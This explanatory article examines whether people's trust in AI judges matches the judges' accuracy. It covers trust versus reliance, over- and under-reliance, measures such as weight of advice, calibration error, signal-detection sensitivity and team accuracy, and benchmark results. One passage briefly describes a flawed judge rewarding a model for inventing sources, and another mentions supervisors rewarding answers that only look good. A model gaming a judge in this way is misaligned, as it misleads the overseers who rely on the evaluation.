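# Whether people's trust in AI judges matches the judges' accuracy

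## AI judges, trust and reliance

An AI judge is an AI model that evaluates something, such as an answer, a factual claim or another model's output, and returns a verdict in the form of a label, a score or a preference. Most AI judges are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers adopted it because human evaluation is slow and expensive, while a model can grade many answers cheaply. But AI judges make mistakes, so anyone who uses their verdicts has to decide how far to believe them. Researchers who study trust in AI judges examine whether the verdicts people believe are the correct ones.

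### What a judge does with one item

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI judge that checks single sentences from chatbot answers (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). Given the sentence "The Suez Canal opened in 1859 and links the Mediterranean with the Red Sea," the judge would split it into two claims, one about the date and one about geography. It would search the web for evidence on each, pick out useful quotations and write a short rationale explaining that digging began in 1859 but the canal opened in November 1869. It would then rate each claim and the whole sentence, which should be rated "inaccurate" because the date is wrong.

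Jain and colleagues run the judge model 50 times on the same sentence, discard any run whose output breaks the required format, and take the most common rating as the verdict. The judge confidence is the share of the remaining runs that gave this rating. If 48 runs remain and 45 of them rate the sentence inaccurate, the confidence is 45/48, or about 0.94. This share serves as the system's estimate that its verdict is correct, but it directly measures only how consistently the model gives the same rating. To test whether it also tracks correctness, researchers have to compare verdicts with gold labels, the answers they treat as correct, which come from careful human raters or from a checkable fact.

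Besides checking facts, AI judges commonly do rubric scoring and pairwise comparison. In rubric scoring, the judge grades one output against a list of written criteria. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of how well models handle legal work, has a judge award points item by item and reports the share of available points that each model earned. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a template for a looser version, in which the judge rates a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one.

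These forms differ in what makes a verdict correct. A verdict about when a canal opened is correct if it matches the actual date. No such fact settles which of two answers is more helpful, so the gold label for helpfulness is usually whichever answer human raters preferred.

### Accuracy, trust and reliance

In ordinary speech, "I trust this tool" can mean that the tool is good, that the speaker believes it, or that the speaker uses it. For an AI judge, accuracy is how often its verdicts match the gold labels. Trust is a person's belief that the verdicts are correct, which the person can state as a rating or a probability. Reliance is whether the person adopts a verdict, moves their own answer partway towards it, or ignores it.

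An AI judge's accuracy, people's trust in it and their reliance on it don't always match. An editor might run every sentence of a newsletter past a fact-checking judge that is right about 95 sentences in 100, yet think it is right about half the time because she once caught it in a mistake about her home town. Or she might trust it completely but rely on it little, looking up every date by hand because her employer insists on a human check. On deadline day, she might cut every sentence the judge flags, even though she thinks little of it, because cutting is easy. If the judge really is poor, she is then relying heavily on an inaccurate tool that she doesn't trust.

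The distinction between trust and reliance draws heavily on research on cockpits, ships and factories. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that research in *Trust in automation* and classed trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They adopted a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs influence attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may still not use it, because they have no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect whether they use it. Trust therefore influences reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose,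 which is broader than a belief that the agent is accurate. But because an AI judge's whole function is to be right, trusting one largely means believing that its verdicts are correct.

Researchers still mix up the terms "trust" and "reliance". Some count how often people agree with an AI system and call the result "demonstrated trust", which combines belief and behaviour in one number. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and found the measures fragmented. They also conclude from recent evidence that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI advice appropriately.

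### Relying too much and too little

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) gave the field the terms misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See give examples of both. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take manual control while it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In a case of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

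Applied to AI judges, over-reliance means following wrong verdicts, or doing worse in those cases than one would have done unaided. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct verdicts. Appropriate reliance means following correct verdicts and rejecting wrong ones. A person who accepts every verdict from a judge that is right 95% of the time gets good results but doesn't meet this last standard, because they also accept the 5% that are wrong. Raees and Papangelis point out, about AI advice in general, that such a person is merely complying.

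Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse of automation to false alarms, which often occur because designers ignore how rare the thing being detected is. Suppose a fact-checking judge reviews 1,000 sentences, 50 of them false, and flags 90% of the false sentences and 10% of the true ones. It flags 45 false sentences and 95 true ones, so about two-thirds of its flags are wrong, even though it classifies 90% of all sentences correctly. An editor would have good reason to be annoyed, but if she stopped reading the flags, she would print 45 errors that the judge had caught.

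One person can over-rely and under-rely on the same judge, and Lee and See also define terms for describing this. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Resolution is how finely trust separates levels of capability, so that a large drop in capability produces a large drop in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. An editor whose trust has low specificity trusts the judge as much on drug interactions, where it may not be excellent, as on dates, where it may be. The equivalent skill for single verdicts is discrimination, which means having more confidence in correct verdicts than in wrong ones.

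None of this older work concerned AI judges. Its concepts apply to them well enough, but only experiments with a language model's verdicts can show how often people over-rely on those verdicts.

### Trust that has the right cause

Suppose two people each think an AI judge's next verdict has a 90% chance of being correct, and the judge is right 90% of the time. One person is confident because they 've compared fifty of its verdicts with primary sources, and the other because they like the page's tidy layout. Both people's trust matches the judge's accuracy, but only the first person's would still match if that accuracy changed.

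*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines a person's trust as warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise. Trustworthiness is relative to a "contract", a stated thing that the system is supposed to do, such as labelling factual claims correctly. The paper gives the example of a user who trusts systems with polished interfaces. This user will often be right, because well-funded projects tend to produce both polished interfaces and accurate models. But the trust is unwarranted even when the model performs well, because the user would trust the system just as much if someone degraded the model and left the interface alone.

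Researchers can test for warranted trust under this definition by measuring people's trust, changing the system's real ability (by crippling it, improving it, or replacing it with an oracle that is always right), and measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. The definition is strict because it excludes trust that only happens to match the system's accuracy. Such trust does no harm while the match lasts, but developers often replace the models behind their products, and the user who based their trust on the layout will still be 90% confident in the verdicts of a worse judge.

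Jacovi and colleagues add that trust requires risk. The user must depend on the system to some extent and must see that a wrong output would do harm. This rules out a good deal of survey data, because asking people whether they trust a model does not measure trust if they already know the answer or if a wrong answer would have no consequences.

### What people do with verdicts

Developers rely on AI judges' verdicts to compare models, as in *PLawBench* for legal work, and to filter material. *When AI Evaluates Its Own Work* (2025) examines a judge meant to filter out defective AI-written physics problems before they reach students.

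Developers also use judges' verdicts to train other models. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the judge marks each criterion of a weighted rubric true or false. The total weight of the satisfied criteria, divided by the sum of the positive weights, is the reward that the model is trained to increase. If answering the question has weight 3 and citing a real source has weight 2, an answer that does only the former should earn 3/5, or 0.6. If the judge wrongly accepts an invented source, the answer earns 1.0, and training rewards the model for inventing sources. *Thomson* (2026) describes how one developer trained its models, using judges only for the open-ended qualities that no program can verify. Mistaken verdicts are also hardest to spot on those qualities.

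Members of the public use AI judges to settle arguments. On the social network X, users reply to a post with a question such as "@grok is this true?" and the platform's assistant, Grok, typically answers within seconds. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 such queries from January and February 2026, and cite an earlier count of 1,555,275 English-language requests to Grok and a rival assistant, Perplexity, over eight months of 2025. X also has its own correction system, Community Notes, in which volunteers write and rate notes on posts, but 84.4% of the 29,294 questioned posts in the main sample received no note and only 3.3% carried a displayed one. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, which made the rest harder to check. These figures show that people use Grok, but not whether they believe it. An automated coding of the queries classed about a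 quarter as rhetorical or as containing no question, and a person who asks Grok may still disregard the reply.

Researchers do not always check AI judges against human raters. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. In 2025, 46% of the papers used an AI judge and 43% used human evaluation, but only 16% explicitly compared the judge with human raters. The survey itself used language models to read the papers, and compared their readings with human ones. In medicine, where errors can do more harm, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 13 of 49 studies involved no human experts in validating the judge, and another 21 involved at most four.

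### Why a judge is hard to judge

People can often tell when an ordinary adviser was wrong, as when a forecaster predicts sun and it rains. Usually no such event tests an AI judge's verdict on a claim or an essay. People also often ask for a verdict because the item is hard, tedious or outside their knowledge, so they are least able to catch the judge's errors where its help would be most useful. Jain and colleagues worry about a version of this problem in the supervision of advanced AI, where people find outputs harder to verify as models take on harder tasks, and may end up rewarding answers that only look good.

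Jacovi and colleagues describe two routes to warranted trust, and users of AI judges have difficulty with both. The first is to examine the system's reasoning, which requires users to understand how the model actually reached its output and to know already what sound reasoning on that task looks like. A layperson reading a rationale about drug interactions lacks that knowledge, however clear the prose. The second is to rely on the system's track record on test items that resemble the user's own. Such a record gives an average, and Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) stress in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that good average quality does not make the verdict on a particular item reliable.

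Ba and colleagues explain that asking several judges can fail as a remedy because different models may share training data, stylistic habits and safety policies, so a panel can agree unanimously for the same wrong reason. Consistency tests are also limited. The screen in *Thomson* checks whether differences between a judge's scores for different answers exceed the noise in its repeated scoring of the same answer, but passing it does not establish that domain experts would agree with the scores. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which compared candidate judges for an AI dental-hygiene coach, likewise notes that such comparisons cannot show whether any of the judges is correct. Establishing that requires a human expert, whose time is scarce and who may also be wrong.

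Matching trust to accuracy requires some way to know which outputs are correct. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that many real decisions have no known correct answer. They are discussing AI-assisted decision making in general, and their objection applies less to a verdict on a canal's opening date than to one on which essay is better. Even in fact-checking, though, experts can disagree about the correct answer. Wack and Warren report an earlier study in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts from X and agreed with one another 59.3% of the time, hardly more often than Grok agreed with a fact-checker (57.9%). When the gold labels come from people who disagree this much, some of a judge's apparent errors will reflect disagreement among those people.

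## How trust and reliance are measured

Researchers can measure trust by asking people what they think of an AI judge, and reliance by recording what people do with its verdicts. To find out whether either matches the judge's accuracy, they must also compare these records with gold labels, which the simplest measures don't do. Researchers developed most of the measures on other decision aids, such as price models and classifiers of hotel reviews, but the same calculations work for AI judges.

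### Trust questionnaires

A trust questionnaire asks people how far they agree with general statements about a system, usually at the end of a session. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used four, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind." Participants rated each from 1 to 7, and the trust score is the average. People who rated one statement highly tended to rate the others highly too (Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this, was 0.89), which suggests that the four statements measure something in common. That may not be a belief in the system's accuracy, and the statement about best interests seems to concern the system's intentions.

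A single trust rating for a whole session doesn't show how trust varied between verdicts. Someone who answers 5 out of 7 may have trusted every verdict moderately, or trusted the correct ones fully and the wrong ones hardly at all. A 5 also doesn't translate into a probability, so there is no way to tell whether it is too high for a judge that is right 85% of the time.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of r = 0.425 between people's trust questionnaire scores and how often they followed the AI's advice, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in following advice. Even a perfect correlation would show only that people who trust the AI more follow its advice more often, because the comparison ignores whether the advice was right. Behaviour can also change when trust scores barely do. When Schemmer and colleagues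 added explanations to an AI's advice, the average trust score went from 4.45 to 4.40, but people who had started with a wrong answer accepted correct advice 39% of the time, up from 30% without explanations.

### Agreement and switching

The agreement rate is the share of a person's final answers that match the AI's verdicts. It looks like a direct measure of reliance, but two people who never see each other's answers will also agree much of the time, simply because both are often right. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) points out that agreement with an independent adviser depends on the person's own accuracy as well as the adviser's. If a question has two possible answers, the person is right with probability h, the judge is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, then:

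agreement = h × a + (1 − h) × (1 − a)

A person who is right 70% of the time and a judge that is right 85% of the time would agree on 64% of items even if the person never read a verdict. Both would be right on 59.5% of items and both wrong on 4.5%. A person who is right 90% of the time would agree with the same judge on 78%. If agreement were used to measure reliance, the more skilled person would appear to rely more on the judge, even though neither person relies on it at all.

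The switching rate avoids this problem by counting only the items on which the person's first answer differed from the judge's verdict. It is the share of those items on which the person then adopted the verdict. To measure it, researchers must record the person's answer before showing them the verdict. A switching rate of 50% can still mean very different things, depending on which half of those verdicts the person adopted.

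### Distance from a numerical verdict

People can move their own estimate part of the way towards a judge's score. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed people a model's prediction of an apartment's price and then asked for their own estimate. They measured the deviation, |m − u|, between the model's prediction m and the person's estimate u. A small deviation suggests that the person followed the model.

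But it may also mean that the person already agreed with it. Suppose an AI judge gives an essay 8 out of 10 and two teachers each settle on 7. Both have a deviation of 1. The first teacher had chosen 7 before seeing the verdict and didn't budge, while the second had chosen 3 and moved most of the way to the judge's score. Weight of advice separates these cases by using the first estimate, u1, as well as the final one, u2:

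weight of advice = |u2 − u1| / |m − u1|

The first teacher's weight of advice is 0/1 = 0, and the second's is 4/5 = 0.8. A value of 0 means the person ignored the verdict, and 1 usually means they adopted it in full. If the first estimate equals the verdict, the denominator is zero, so the measure is undefined.

The vertical bars create another problem by discarding the direction of movement. A third teacher starts at 5, sees the verdict of 8, three points higher, and drops three points to 2. The formula gives her a 1, the same as full adoption. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) uses a version without the bars, which gives her −1. The paper also warns that the ratio becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the verdict is still 8, a teacher who starts at 7.9 and ends at 7 scores −9, even though she moved less than one point.

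Researchers usually cap such values, but at different levels. According to *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), most studies cap the size of the ratio at 1. That paper used a cap of 5 to keep the cases in which people became more confident than the advice. Averages calculated under the two caps aren't directly comparable.

If people average their own estimate with the judge's in proportion to how precise they think each one is, their trust can be inferred from their behaviour using weight of advice. Under the formula in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, a weight w then implies a precision ratio of w / (1 − w). The second teacher's weight of 0.8 gives 0.8/0.2 = 4, so she acted as if the judge's score were four times as precise as her own. But people may not average in this way, and a mean weight of 0.5 can come from a group in which half adopt every score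 and half ignore every score.

Neither deviation nor weight of advice depends on the gold label. If the essay deserved a 3, the second teacher was right before she saw the verdict. Researchers can partly make up for this through their choice of items. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included two apartments with odd layouts, for which the model's predictions were much too high, so a large deviation on them was a good sign.

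### Confidence in single verdicts

A more direct way to measure trust is to ask people how likely each verdict is to be correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, did this with language models' own answers to quiz and exam questions, but the same procedure works for verdicts. It gives a probability for each item, which researchers can score against the gold labels in two ways.

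Expected calibration error measures whether the stated probabilities are right on average. The researcher sorts the items into bins by stated confidence, such as 70–80% and 80–90%. Within each bin, they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that were correct. They then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the items:

ECE = sum over bins of (items in bin / all items) × |average confidence − share correct|

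The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 means every correct verdict received more confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is the score expected if confidence were assigned at random.

Suppose a judge returns 100 verdicts, of which 80 are correct, and a user states 80% confidence in every one. All 100 items fall into one bin, where the average confidence is 0.80 and the share correct is 0.80, so the calibration error is zero. Calibration is perfect. Yet the user has no idea which 20 verdicts are wrong. There are 80 × 20 = 1,600 ways to pair a correct verdict with a wrong one, and the user's confidence is tied in all of them. With the usual half credit for ties, the AUC is exactly 0.5. (The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print gives ties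 no credit and would return 0, which would wrongly suggest that the user had the verdicts backwards.)

A second user states 75% confidence in each of the 80 correct verdicts and 65% in each of the 20 wrong ones. Her AUC is 1 because she always gives the correct verdicts more confidence, but her calibration error is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.33, which is very poor. She would still be more useful for checking the judge's work, since she could send every verdict below 70% for a second look and catch every mistake, while the first user could only check verdicts at random.

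Calibration error also ignores direction, so equal overconfidence and underconfidence get the same score. It depends, too, on which items the researcher picks. Steyvers and colleagues chose their questions so that the models' own confidence was spread fairly evenly from low to high, and the two models given multiple-choice questions were right on only 55% and 50% of them. A user whose trust suits an ordinary mix of questions might look badly overconfident on a set like that. Calibration error also requires many ratings to fill its bins, and with 40 questions per person, the team could calculate it only for whole groups. They could calculate AUC for each participant, but AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so someone who rates every correct verdict 3% and every wrong one 2% gets a perfect score.

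People's stated confidence doesn't show whether they act on it. To find that out, researchers have to watch what people do when they disagree with an AI judge's verdict.

### First answer, verdict, final answer

In the two-step design, a person answers a question, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system, where "judge" confusingly means the person who decides. Schemmer and colleagues used it to define four outcomes:

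| First answer | AI's verdict | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Correct | Wrong | Correct | Correct self-reliance |
| Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

They leave out every case in which the first answer already matches the verdict. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, who adopted the scheme for a disease-screening tool, explain that such cases don't reveal whether the person relied on the AI or simply held the same view. From the cases that are left, Schemmer and colleagues calculate two ratios:

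relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / all cases with a wrong first answer and a correct verdict

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / all cases with a correct first answer and a wrong verdict

Both range from 0 to 1, and a person who always took the right side in a disagreement would score 1 on each.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the scheme on 199 people who classified 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake. The AI advice came from an older kind of text classifier, not a language model. The classifier was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. When the classifier highlighted the words that had influenced its output, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance changed little, at 69.5%.

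Researchers need both ratios because one may rise as the other falls. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. People who saw examples may just have become more willing to accept whatever the AI advised.

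When most of the advice is correct, a single combined score for appropriate reliance can rise simply because people accept more of it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations raised its overall score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the paper cautions that the gain is not evidence that people had become better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

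### Separating discrimination from a habit of accepting

Signal detection theory can separate skill at spotting wrong advice from a general readiness to accept advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to cases where a person's first answer conflicts with the AI's. In these cases, the hit rate is the share of the AI's correct verdicts that the person accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of its wrong verdicts that the person accepts. When a question has only two possible answers, the hit rate equals relative AI reliance, and the false-alarm rate equals 1 minus relative self-reliance.

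Two further numbers come from these rates:

sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

bias: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes 0.84 and 0.3 becomes −0.52. A sensitivity of 0 means the person accepts wrong verdicts as often as correct ones. A negative bias means the person tends to accept verdicts whether or not they are correct, and a positive bias means the person tends to reject them. The formulas assume that the person's impressions of correct and wrong verdicts follow two normal curves of equal width.

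These formulas suggest a different reading of the hotel-review results. Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% relative self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But without explanations, people accepted 29.6% of correct advice and 28.1% of wrong advice, a sensitivity of about 0.04, so they hardly distinguished between the two. They mostly kept their first answers, which was the right choice when the advice was wrong. With highlighted words, the group averages give a sensitivity of about 0.23, which is better but still low.

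Sensitivity combines people's insight into the judge's accuracy with insight into their own. If a question has two possible answers and a person disagrees with the judge, exactly one of them is right. Someone who knows when they are guessing can therefore accept the verdict when they feel unsure and reject it when they feel certain, and may achieve high sensitivity without examining any verdict or rationale. The two-step design can't separate the two kinds of insight unless researchers also collect confidence ratings.

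Bias is worth measuring even when accuracy stays the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people decide whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. They used the same two formulas, but counted a hit when someone correctly reported a theme. People who received an AI's recommendation needed less evidence to report a theme than people who worked alone, although overall accuracy did not differ significantly. A similar shift among people using a fact-checking judge could lead them to flag more true sentences and miss fewer false ones, and an overall accuracy figure might not show it.

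### From disagreements to team accuracy

Berger and colleagues use the hit and false-alarm rates to calculate how often a person who sees the AI's advice ends up with the correct answer. They assume that the person and the AI make errors independently, and that nobody changes their mind after finding that the AI agrees with them. There are then three ways to finish with a correct answer. The person and the AI may both be right from the start, the person may be right and reject a wrong verdict, or the person may be wrong and accept a correct one. Adding the three probabilities gives:

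team accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × (1 − false-alarm rate) + (1 − h) × a × hit rate

Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, the judge is right 85% of the time, and both assess the same 2,000 claims. Both are right on 1,190 claims, only the judge is right on 510, only the person is right on 210, and both are wrong on 90. With a hit rate of 0.80, the person accepts the judge's verdict on 408 of the 510. With a false-alarm rate of 0.60, the person keeps their own correct answer on 84 of the 210. The total is 1,190 + 408 + 84 = 1,682 correct answers, or 84.1%, so human review here lowers accuracy below the judge's 85%. If the false-alarm rate is 0.30, the person keeps 147 correct answers, and team accuracy rises to 87.25%.

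The team does better than the judge alone only if the person rejects more wrong verdicts than correct ones. Here, with a hit rate of 0.80, the person rejects 102 correct verdicts. They must therefore reject more than 102 of the 210 wrong verdicts, which requires a false-alarm rate below about 0.51.

Team accuracy also depends on bias, which is how readily a person accepts verdicts. The person with the false-alarm rate of 0.60 has a sensitivity of 0.59. Someone with the same sensitivity who accepts verdicts more readily could have a hit rate of 0.964 and a false-alarm rate of 0.888. Their team accuracy would be about 0.853, slightly better than the judge's. They would follow far more wrong verdicts than the first person but still be right more often, because the judge is so much more accurate than they are that almost any time they reject a verdict, they are more likely to be wrong than the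 judge is.

The assumption of independent errors is doubtful for AI judges, since a claim that is hard for a person may well be hard for a model. Suppose the person and the judge have the same accuracy as before but are both wrong on 200 claims instead of 90. Then both are right on 1,300 claims, only the judge is right on 400, and only the person is right on 100. With a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30, team accuracy is (1,300 + 320 + 70) / 2,000 = 0.845. The team is no longer more accurate than the judge, although the person handles disagreements just as well as before.

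The rates can be hard to observe. In one of the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, ChatGPT 3.5 fact-checked news headlines, so the dataset is direct evidence about an AI judge. Participants saw the fact-check together with the headline and never gave a first answer, so Berger and colleagues had to estimate acceptance by comparing them with a separate group who saw no fact-check. If 60% of the unaided group disagree with a verdict but only 45% of those who see it do, then an estimated quarter of the people who would have disagreed changed their minds. If disagreement is higher among those who see the verdict, the acceptance rate counts as zero.

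Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's verdict may change how they treat the verdict. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people corrected a transparent model's errors better in an experiment that asked for an estimate before showing them the model. People who ask Grok whether a post is true usually haven't written down an answer first, so experiments that collect one may make people look more careful than they are in everyday use.

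### Competing definitions of appropriate reliance

The 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis measured reliance in many different ways. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance. Relative AI reliance was used in 10 studies and relative self-reliance in 9. The agreement rate and the switching rate were each used in 8, although neither measures whether the advice people relied on was correct. The review included only studies with some objective measure of appropriate reliance, so measurement in the wider field is probably less rigorous.

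Raees and Papangelis sort the studies into three views of appropriate reliance. Under the traditional view, used in ten studies, researchers compare the final decision with the AI's advice. Following wrong advice counts as over-reliance, whatever the person thought beforehand. The appropriateness view, also used in ten, follows Schemmer and colleagues in considering only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. The dominance view, used in two, is based on whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the person. It names all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. Switching from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one is "beneficial over-reliance" under this view but appropriate reliance under the traditional one.

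The choice of view can greatly change the over-reliance rate. In the earlier example, the person has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30, with independent errors, and the judge is wrong on 300 of the 2,000 claims. The person's final answer matches the judge's wrong answer on 153 of those 300, so the traditional view gives an over-reliance rate of 51%. But the person was already wrong on 90 of the 153 before seeing the verdict. The appropriateness view counts only the other 63, where the person gave up a correct answer, and divides them by the 210 claims the person first got right and the judge got wrong, which gives 30%. The formula in the review's appendix divides the same 63 by all 720 disagreements, which gives 9%. Those disagreements include cases where the judge was right, so the rate also depends on how often the judge is right. The appendix also inverts the formula for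 weight of advice, so scoring a person who ignores the advice entirely would require dividing by zero.

Raees and Papangelis call for a shared framework and standard measures, and suggest building the framework around cases where the person's first decision and the AI's advice differ in correctness. They are right that a common standard would make experiments easier to compare. But with the person and judge in this example, a standard based on disagreements would exclude 1,280 of 2,000 verdicts, including the 90 in which both were wrong. When an editor half believes a false claim and a judge confirms it, she may stop looking, which makes this one of the more dangerous cases in fact-checking. Her answer doesn't change, so the two ratios don't measure the harm, but a rise in her confidence would reveal it.

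The review also distinguishes objective measures of behaviour from subjective ratings, which it says capture only perceptions. That criticism is fair to general questionnaires but less fair to a person's stated probability that a particular verdict is correct, which researchers can score against a gold label as strictly as they score a decision. The review's list of subjective measures includes confidence in one's own decision but not this kind of confidence in the AI's. A standard that omitted it would measure reliance but not trust.

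It is also unclear what score people should aim for. Schemmer and colleagues argue that the right levels of the two ratios depend on the task. In their own study, they count reliance as appropriate if the person and the AI together outperform either one alone, which neither of their groups did. The consequences of a mistake also differ between tasks. An editor who wrongly rejects a correct verdict may lose ten minutes looking up a date, while a pharmacist who accepts a wrong one about a drug interaction may harm a patient. The same ratios could therefore be sensible in one of these jobs and reckless in the other.

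Raees and Papangelis acknowledge that researchers have mostly tested these measures on classification tasks with a fixed correct answer. When the gold label is only what some raters preferred, as when they choose the better of two essays, the ratios can count a difference in taste as under-reliance.

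## How accurate AI judges are and whether their own confidence shows it

A user's trust should match how often a judge is correct, but a judge's measured accuracy depends on the task and the source of the gold labels. Many judges also give a confidence figure with each verdict, which a user might reasonably take as a guide, but it is often too high.

### What counts as a correct verdict

Some gold labels are based on facts that anyone can check. JudgeBench, a test for AI judges, contains 350 pairs of answers to questions in mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong, so a judge that picks the wrong one has made a mistake even if people prefer that answer.

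Other gold labels come from experts, who disagree about exam answers as well as posts on X. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, cites an experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 law exams. The highest and lowest grades for the same exam differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18.

Gold labels can also be mistaken. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared JEV, a cheap judge that returns only a label and probabilities, with GPT-6 Astra and other language models. One test, HaluEval, asks whether the supplied evidence supports an answer. On a sample of 240 answers, GPT-6 Astra disagreed with 32 of the gold labels and JEV disagreed with 30. A team member then reviewed these cases without seeing the labels or verdicts. Against the corrected labels, GPT-6 Astra had 4 errors and JEV had 10, so GPT-6 Astra's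 accuracy rose from 87% to 98% and it moved from slightly behind JEV to ahead. The true figures may be a little lower, because the review concentrated on cases where at least one judge had disagreed with the label and would have missed most mistaken labels that both judges agreed with.

Agreement with people is a weaker standard than correctness, because a judge and a human rater who both believe a fluent falsehood agree perfectly. Correlation is a weak measure even of agreement. It shows whether a judge's scores rise and fall with people's scores, but not whether they are too high or too low. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, give the example of a judge that marks every answer about 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1, yet has a correlation of 0.95 with human raters. They prefer Cohen's kappa, which counts actual agreement and allows for chance:

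kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a judge and a grader agree on 80% of pass-or-fail decisions and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. For the harsh judge in the example, kappa is only 0.45.

### Accuracy on different tasks

Li and colleagues tested recent models on HaluEval, JudgeBench and RewardBench, in which the judge picks the better of two answers to more ordinary requests. The figures are percentages of verdicts that matched the original gold labels:

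| Judge | RewardBench | HaluEval | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.1 | 86.1 | 64.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 87.6 | 88.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3 | 87.4 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9 | 89.9 | 93.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5 | 88.4 | 93.1 |

GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, comes within about 3 points of GPT-6 Astra on RewardBench but is 29 points behind on JudgeBench, where the judge often has to work out the answer itself. Judges did much worse when they had no evidence to check a response against. Human raters labelled half of a set of 200 general responses as containing false information, and GPT-5.4 matched their labels 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Mistaken labels may account for some of the disagreement. Li and colleagues did not run GPT-6 Astra on these responses.

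Small models that people can run on their own computers can be poor judges. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two such models' scores for 300 answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, with the average of nine human raters. The correlation was 0.275 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.340 for Qwen2.5-7B, and LLaMA-3-8B scored answers 23 points too high on average. LLaMA-3-8B's correlation was 0.59 on factual questions but 0.03 on mathematics. The answers all came from a version of GPT-2, a tiny and long-outdated model, so the figures may not apply to better-written text.

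Yet Llama-3.1-8B, a model of the same size, reached a correlation of 0.80 with human raters when Han and colleagues tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers. Those judges had a reference answer to compare each response with, which probably explains much of the difference. Larger models weren't always better. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters had an average kappa of 0.811 with the human raters, while a later one with 405 billion had 0.790. The human raters' average kappa with one another was 0.801.

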